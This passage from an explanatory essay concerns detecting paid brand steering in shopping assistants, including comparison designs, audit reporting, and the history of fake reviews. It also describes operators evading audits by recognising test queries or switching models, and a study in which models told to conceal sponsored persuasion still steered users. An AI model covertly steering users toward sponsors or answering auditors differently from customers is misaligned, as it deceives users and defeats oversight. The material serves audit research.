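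| Site's assistant, ordinary request / table first | 19% / 12% | 7 (4.9 to 9.1) |
| Plain API, ordinary request / table first | 10% / 10% | 0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

The assistant recommends Brand H about twice as often as the plain model does. Ordinary web search explains little of this difference, since the assistant's share is still 8 points (5.9 to 10.1) above that of the API with search on. The pages the assistant cites don't explain much of it either. The preference on the site seems to have grown since March, though the smaller March sample makes the size of the increase uncertain.

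Asking for a table reduces the gap between the assistant and the API from 9 points to 2. This is consistent with the preference coming from an instruction or advertisement in the assistant's context, but it is weaker evidence than the other comparisons because nobody has tested how trained preferences respond to such requests.

The preference therefore most likely comes from something the site added or changed after March. It could be a line in the system prompt, advertising text, a new ranking in the site's product database, or further training by the site. A switch to another version of the model is less likely but possible.

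None of these comparisons explains the plain model's own 10%, part of which the developer could have trained into it for money.

### From effect to intent

Even if the auditor knew that the system prompt caused the preference, she couldn't conclude that Brand H had paid. The site might have told its assistant to prefer headphones that customers seldom return, and Brand H's headphones might have few returns. The answers could look the same as if Brand H had paid. Qiu and Mei likewise point out that paid advertising, self-preference and interference by outside sellers have similar observable effects.

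To establish intent, she needs records of what people at the company agreed and did.

| Record | Question it could answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and invoices | Did Brand H pay, and for what? | Did the payment change any answers? |
| System prompts and their revision history | Did the operator tell the assistant to favour Brand H, and when? | Did the operator do it for money? |
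| Training data and reward rules | Did the developer reward mentions of Brand H? | Did a preference pass through unrelated data? |
| Logs of everything sent to the model | Which advertisements and web pages did the model receive? | Who put the pages on the web? |

The records are most convincing together. If Brand H signed a contract in April for "preferred placement in assistant answers", the operator added Brand H to the system prompt that week, and Brand H's share then rose, little doubt would remain. A contract for labelled banner ads would be much weaker evidence, because the company could have kept those ads separate from the answers.

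Some of these records may become easier to obtain for ChatGPT. The EU designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and it must meet further obligations by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). These include independent audits, a public repository of advertisements and data access for approved researchers (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

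The repository could help an auditor find out whether Brand H advertises on ChatGPT, but not whether the advertising affects the answers. Researchers can request internal data only to study broad risks to society or the company's measures against them. It is also unclear how far the rules cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. None of this would give the headphone auditor access to the comparison site's contracts.

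### What an audit report should contain

An audit report should give other people enough information to repeat the test and disagree with its conclusions.

- **The plan.** The auditor should publish the claim, the sample size and the threshold that she fixed in advance, and mark any test that she added after seeing the answers.
- **The requests.** She should print them word for word, with their original spelling, and say how often and in what order she sent them.
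- **The conditions.** These include dates, times, country, language, type of account, and whether memory and search were on. Wang and colleagues also ask researchers to state whether they used an API or the public product.
- **The versions.** She should separate what she knows from what she was told. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT on its website which model it was, for example, they couldn't verify the answer.
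- **The raw answers.** She should keep the full text, screenshots and cited links, along with the instructions and software that she used to score them.

Raw answers are worth keeping because scoring errors can be large and hard to notice. In an early run, Maier and colleagues gave the judge model too little room to finish its reasoning, so it never reached a verdict. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of about 65%. They had stored every reply, so other researchers can rescore them.

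Before publishing, the auditor should send the company her requests, their dates and a sample of the answers, and give it reasonable time to respond. She should finish her tests first, in case the company changes the assistant when it hears from her. Her questions should be precise, because a company could truthfully deny that advertisers "control" its answers even if they pay for a line in the system prompt. She can ask whether any instruction, product ranking or training data has favoured Brand H since March, and whether Brand H or its owner has paid the site for anything. She should include the reply in her report and list any questions the company didn't answer.

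The conclusion should claim no more than the comparisons support. For Brand H, she could write: "The site's assistant recommended Brand H in 19% of answers to 500 headphone requests, compared with 10% for the same model without the site's additions. Ordinary web search explained little of the difference. The cause is probably something the site added or changed after March. We do not know whether Brand H paid for it." If the company hasn't confirmed which model it uses, "the same model" should become "the model the site says it uses".

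## Keeping the audit useful when the other side adapts

An operator that reads a published audit learns which requests the auditor sent and which signals she counted, and can change its assistant accordingly. Sellers who buy fake reviews have been adapting to detection for about two decades, so their history gives some idea of which signals keep working.

### How fake reviews changed

| How sellers got fakes | Signal that weakened | Signal that survived |
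|---|---|---|
| Copied text | The wording of a single review | Near-duplicates across reviews |
| Commissioned writers | Near-duplicates | The writer's account and habits |
| Real buyers, refunded | Proof of purchase, photos, length | Shared reviewers, bursts, later complaints |
| Machine-written text | Human judgement of the text | Account history, ratings, customer visits |

These stages overlap, and copying never disappeared. A copied review can read well because a real customer may have written the original, so early researchers searched for duplicates. This method still worked on the Yelp reviews that Mukherjee and colleagues collected in 2012.

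Commissioned writers produce new text, but they could still be identified from their accounts. *To Catch a Fake* (Rahman, Carbunar and colleagues, 2015) cites prices of $1 to $10 a review and describes a classifier that was 94% accurate on Yelp reviews. Its two most useful signals were how many reviews the account had posted and how many of those were for businesses within 50 miles. The classifier would probably do worse on ordinary reviews, because Rahman and colleagues chose short, generic reviews as their fakes and preferred Yelp's most established members for the genuine ones.

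Next, sellers recruited real customers to write the reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) examines the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers find these buyers, which averaged about 16,000 members. The buyer orders the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid a commission, typically around $6. Because the purchase is real, Amazon labels the review as verified.

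This weakened several signs that shoppers trust. The reviews that Amazon later deleted were longer and had more photos than those it kept, and they were about as likely to be verified. Timing remained informative, since the number of reviews per week nearly doubled when recruiting began. The overlap between reviewers also remained informative, and UCLA Anderson Review's *To Spot Fake Online Reviews, Target the Reviewers* points out that more realistic text can't hide it. Sellers also couldn't control the reviews that came after they stopped recruiting. The share of one-star reviews then rose by about 70%, which He and colleagues take as evidence that most of the products were poor.

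Amazon eventually deleted 43% of the reviews of products whose sellers recruited fake reviewers, compared with 23% for competing products. But half of the deletions took more than 53 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less, so the sellers had usually made their extra sales before Amazon deleted the reviews.

Machine-written text made fake reviews even cheaper to produce. Gambetti and Han (2023), in *Combat AI With AI*, had GPT-3 write 12,000 restaurant reviews, each based on a genuine one. Eighty people couldn't reliably pick out the machine-written review in 38 pairs. Gambetti and Han also trained a classifier and ran it on reviews that Yelp's filter had let through. The reviews it labelled machine-written had higher ratings, came from less established accounts, and were more often about restaurants that got fewer visits, according to phone location data. Nobody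 had confirmed these labels, though, and honest beginners may write more like GPT-3 than experienced reviewers do.

The fake review signals that lasted depend on things that are hard to change, such as accounts, willing buyers and customers visiting in person. An assistant's answers involve none of these, so an auditor needs another reason to expect steering to stay detectable.

### Why a bigger effect is easier to detect

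One possible reason is that a campaign big enough to matter may also be big enough to notice. Rahman and colleagues worked this out for Yelp ratings. Suppose a restaurant has *n* genuine reviews with an average of *μ* stars, and its owner wants to raise that average by *δ* using only five-star fakes. The number of fakes needed is

$$q = \frac{n\,\delta}{5 - \mu - \delta}$$

A one-star restaurant with *n* reviews needs the fewest fakes to raise its average by half a star: *n*/7 five-star reviews. A restaurant with a higher average needs more, because each five-star review is closer to that average and so raises it less.

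| Genuine average | Fakes needed for half a star, with 140 genuine reviews |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 |
| 3.0 | 47 |
| 3.5 | 70 |
| 4.0 | 140 |

Suppose that genuine reviews arrive at a steady rate. Chance makes some periods busier than others, but even the busiest should exceed the average by less than about √*n* reviews. With *n* = 140 genuine reviews, that is about 12, while the campaign needs at least 20. In general the campaign needs at least *n*/7 reviews, which is more than √*n* for any restaurant with more than 49 genuine reviews, so the owner of such a restaurant can't move the rating without exceeding the normal range.

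The argument assumes that genuine reviews arrive steadily and that the detector knows their normal rate, which a long campaign can distort. It offers no protection to restaurants with fewer than 50 genuine reviews. It also assumes that the owner wants to raise the true average by half a star, but Yelp rounds the rating it displays to the nearest half star. If 140 reviews average 3.74, the page shows 3.5 stars, and two fake five-star reviews are enough to make it show 4.

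Of 90 businesses that Yelp had publicly flagged for suspicious reviews, 60 had at least one spike in positive reviews, compared with one of 100 legitimate businesses. With other signals added, the system missed 5 of the 90 and wrongly flagged 3 of the 100. The legitimate businesses were unusually safe examples, such as a Ritz-Carlton hotel, so an ordinary business is probably more likely to be wrongly flagged. Even a 3% false positive rate would matter. The full system flagged 244 of the roughly 5,500 businesses with reviews in three cities, and a 3% rate would produce about 165 flags if all of them were honest.

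Spikes can also have a fairly innocent cause. Yelp holds events for its most active members, and 24 of 149 venues that hosted one had a spike in positive reviews within two weeks.

### Training a detector on many kinds of campaign

When a detector relies on one signal, sellers have a reason to avoid that signal. Ge, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection*, tried to prevent this by training a single detector on nine types of simulated campaign, each designed to avoid a different set of behavioural signals. They compared it with averaging the scores of nine detectors, one for each type.

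The results below are the probability that a detector gives a manipulated period a higher score than an unmanipulated one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Simulated campaigns | Nine detectors, averaged | One detector trained on all nine types |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, equal mix of types | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Amazon, half of the hardest type | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Yelp, equal mix of types | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Yelp, half of the hardest type | 0.73 | 0.76 |

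Training on everything together helped, but only modestly in three of the four cases. On the hardest type alone, the combined detector scored 0.74 on Amazon and 0.71 on Yelp. The simulations also support the idea of a trade-off, since the five of nine types that avoided signals based on the rating distribution raised the product's rating very little. Those five were also the easiest for the combined detector to catch.

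No real seller took part, and the same program generated the campaigns for training and testing. Ge and colleagues also counted a period as unmanipulated when the program failed to find a suitable campaign for it, so the detector may partly have learned what makes the program fail.

An auditor of chatbots can borrow the approach when she sets her threshold on models with a planted bias, by instructing some of those models, in various ways, to hide their preference. No published study has done this for brands.

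### Does the same trade-off apply to models?

An assistant has no average rating to move, but the effect of steering is in one way more directly tied to the evidence of it. If an operator wants its customers to see Brand H recommended 9 percentage points more often, the assistant has to recommend Brand H 9 points more often. The auditor counts those recommendations, so disguising the wording doesn't change the result.

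Disguising the wording also seems to make the steering less effective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, telling the model to conceal its intent cut sponsored choices from 61.2% to 40.7%, which removed about 60% of the gain from persuasion over neutral descriptions.

This argument is weaker than the one about ratings, where arithmetic fixes the minimum number of fakes, because no such rule fixes how much a model loses through concealment. The 60% figure comes from five models given one set of instructions, and later models might lose less. Concealment also made shoppers less likely to notice the promotion, but each saw only one conversation. An auditor who counts caveats over many answers should do much better, because most of the gap in caveats remained.

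The larger problem is that steering may be profitable even when its effect is small. A restaurant owner whose fake reviews add a twentieth of a star has probably wasted the money, but a shopping assistant can repeat a slight preference millions of times. The next table assumes that results vary between requests as much as in the headphone case, that the auditor sends each request ten times to the assistant and ten times to the reference, and that she wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

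| Rise in Brand H's share | Different requests needed | Cost of answers | Extra recommendations per 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 56 | $6 | 900,000 |
| 3 points | 500 | $50 | 300,000 |
| 1 point | 4,500 | $450 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 points | 18,000 | $1,800 | 50,000 |

If 2% of the extra recommendations led to a sale with a profit of $30, a one-point rise would earn Brand H $60,000. The auditor could afford the answers needed to detect that rise, but she would struggle to find 4,500 distinct headphone requests. A harmless difference between the site's version of the model and her reference could also easily produce an effect that small by itself.

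### When the operator recognises the auditor

The count is also useless if the operator gives auditors different answers from the ones it gives customers. A recent example of a company preparing for a known test involves advertisements rather than chatbots. Anyone can search the ads on Meta's platforms in a public library, which Japanese regulators used to check for scams. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025), internal documents show that Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan were searching for, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

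A Meta spokesperson said the removals reflected genuine enforcement (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The removals did take real scam ads off the platforms as well as out of the library. But searching for those names no longer revealed much about scams that used other names.

A company that controls the only way to query its system can go further by showing the auditor one model and then switching to another. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers this case. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor with only one source of answers can't detect any manipulation that makes those answers pass her test, however many questions she sends.

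One solution is to check the company's answers against a second source that the company doesn't control. The two sources needn't match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they disagree when the company is honest. In a test on census data, the match was right 94.2% of the time, so an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons. A count well above that suggests manipulation. With those 127 comparisons, out of 750 queries, the method caught manipulation 70% of the time.

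Shopping answers are much noisier. Two ChatGPT answers to the same request share less than a fifth of their products, so the auditor has to compare how often Brand H appears in each source instead of looking for individual mismatches. She also has to measure the normal level of disagreement herself, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that a company supplying that figure can set it high enough to hide the manipulation.

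Another approach hides which questions matter. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a test of whether a system approves two groups of people equally often. With 400 questions split evenly between the groups, a company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. If the auditor knows the true answers to five questions, her chance of catching a change is only about 2%, assuming the company fails to recognise each of those five 80% of the time.

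In this protocol, the company has to lock in its answers to a larger set of questions, and the auditor then retrieves the answers she wants without revealing which ones they are. With 2,000 questions, according to the protocol's formulas, the company would need to change about 220 answers to be fairly sure of passing, and the chance of catching it rises to about 37%. The 220 is a cautious estimate, and a company might pass with fewer changes, so the real improvement could be smaller.

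On credit, criminal justice and hate speech data, the protocol often roughly doubled the calculated chance of detection, but on the hate speech data that chance stayed very small even with 50 known answers. Godinot and colleagues tested yes-or-no classifiers, not chatbots. A company would presumably follow the protocol only if a regulator required it.

### Sending requests that look like a customer's

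An auditor without a regulator's powers can still make her requests harder to prepare for by keeping some unpublished and changing them between audits. To do this and still publish every request she uses, she can collect 1,000 requests and split them at random. She uses 500 now and publishes them with the results, then keeps the other 500 for the next audit. If she leaves a sealed copy of the full list with a third party at the start, she can later show that she didn't choose the second half to suit her conclusion.

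The split also tests for adaptation. If Brand H's share later falls for the published requests but not for the unpublished ones, the operator has probably corrected the assistant's answers to the published requests without removing the steering elsewhere. No study has measured how well this test works against a chatbot operator.

Requests from real conversations should be harder to spot as tests than ones an auditor invents. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected a set that is a good starting point, but an operator can download the same public conversations. The model that picked out the requests may also have missed some that were phrased less obviously.

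She should then send them through ordinary consumer accounts. Wang and colleagues spread their questions over three to five paid accounts per company and sent at most 150 every three hours, partly to avoid bot detection. At that rate, sending 500 requests ten times each would take 100 hours. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used no accounts and sent their requests through changing home internet addresses in the Netherlands.

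Starting every question in a fresh session allows a clean comparison but may not look much like a regular customer's behavior. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still route some accounts or requests to a different model without the researchers knowing. An auditor can reduce this risk by asking volunteers to send a few requests each from accounts they already use, although the account histories would then affect the answers.

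### Using conversations that customers donate

Donated conversations avoid the problem of audit questions being recognized, because the assistant answered before anyone planned to audit those answers. They can also supply old answers that an auditor didn't save.

Researchers have collected users' chat histories on a fairly large scale. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported their full ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations going back to December 2022. The study examined health advice, but an auditor could search a similar collection for mentions of brands.

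Even that many conversations may be too few for one product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2% of ChatGPT conversations ask for product or service recommendations, which would be about 4,000 here. If one in fifty of those concerned headphones, the auditor would have 80 conversations, spread over more than three years and many versions of the model. She needs about 200 to detect even a doubling from 10%. With a small shop's assistant, she would have far fewer users to ask for conversations, and they may not be able to export them.

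Donors also differ from other users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 users of the chatbot service Character.AI shared their chat histories. People were more likely to share if they had used chatbots for longer, were single or disclosed more about themselves, and less likely if they used the service more intensively or reported higher well-being. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could adjust only for characteristics they had measured. If an operator steers mainly its heaviest users, a donated sample might understate the effect.

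Donated conversations are therefore probably most useful as the second source that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend. The auditor can send the donors' requests to the assistant herself, soon after the donors did, and compare how often Brand H appears. If it appears in 19% of the donors' answers and 10% of hers, the operator may be treating her differently, or it may be using the donors' histories to personalise their answers.

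### Repeating audits and checking records

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* notes that companies often update models silently, so a single audit goes out of date quickly. Auditing after each known update is a sensible minimum, but it would miss a campaign that an operator starts by editing the system prompt.

Amazon's slow deletions show why the interval between audits matters. Nobody knows how long paid steering in assistants typically lasts. If a steering campaign lasted six days, like the median review campaign, a one-day audit every 30 days would have a 20% chance of falling during the campaign, and a weekly audit would have an 86% chance. The auditor should vary the day so the operator can't predict it. She also needs a stricter significance threshold, because 52 weekly tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms for an unsteered assistant.

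Auditors can use company records to detect a campaign even after it has ended, but only some auditors have the legal power to demand the records, and the company still chooses what to hand over. Godinot and colleagues list cases in which companies delayed access to data, never provided it or supplied data with errors.

An auditor can use donated conversations to check a company's logs. If 200 customers have given her their conversations, she can ask the company for its logs of the same period without saying which conversations she has. The logs should contain all the donated conversations, with the same answers. If some are missing or different, she has good reason to distrust the rest of the logs.
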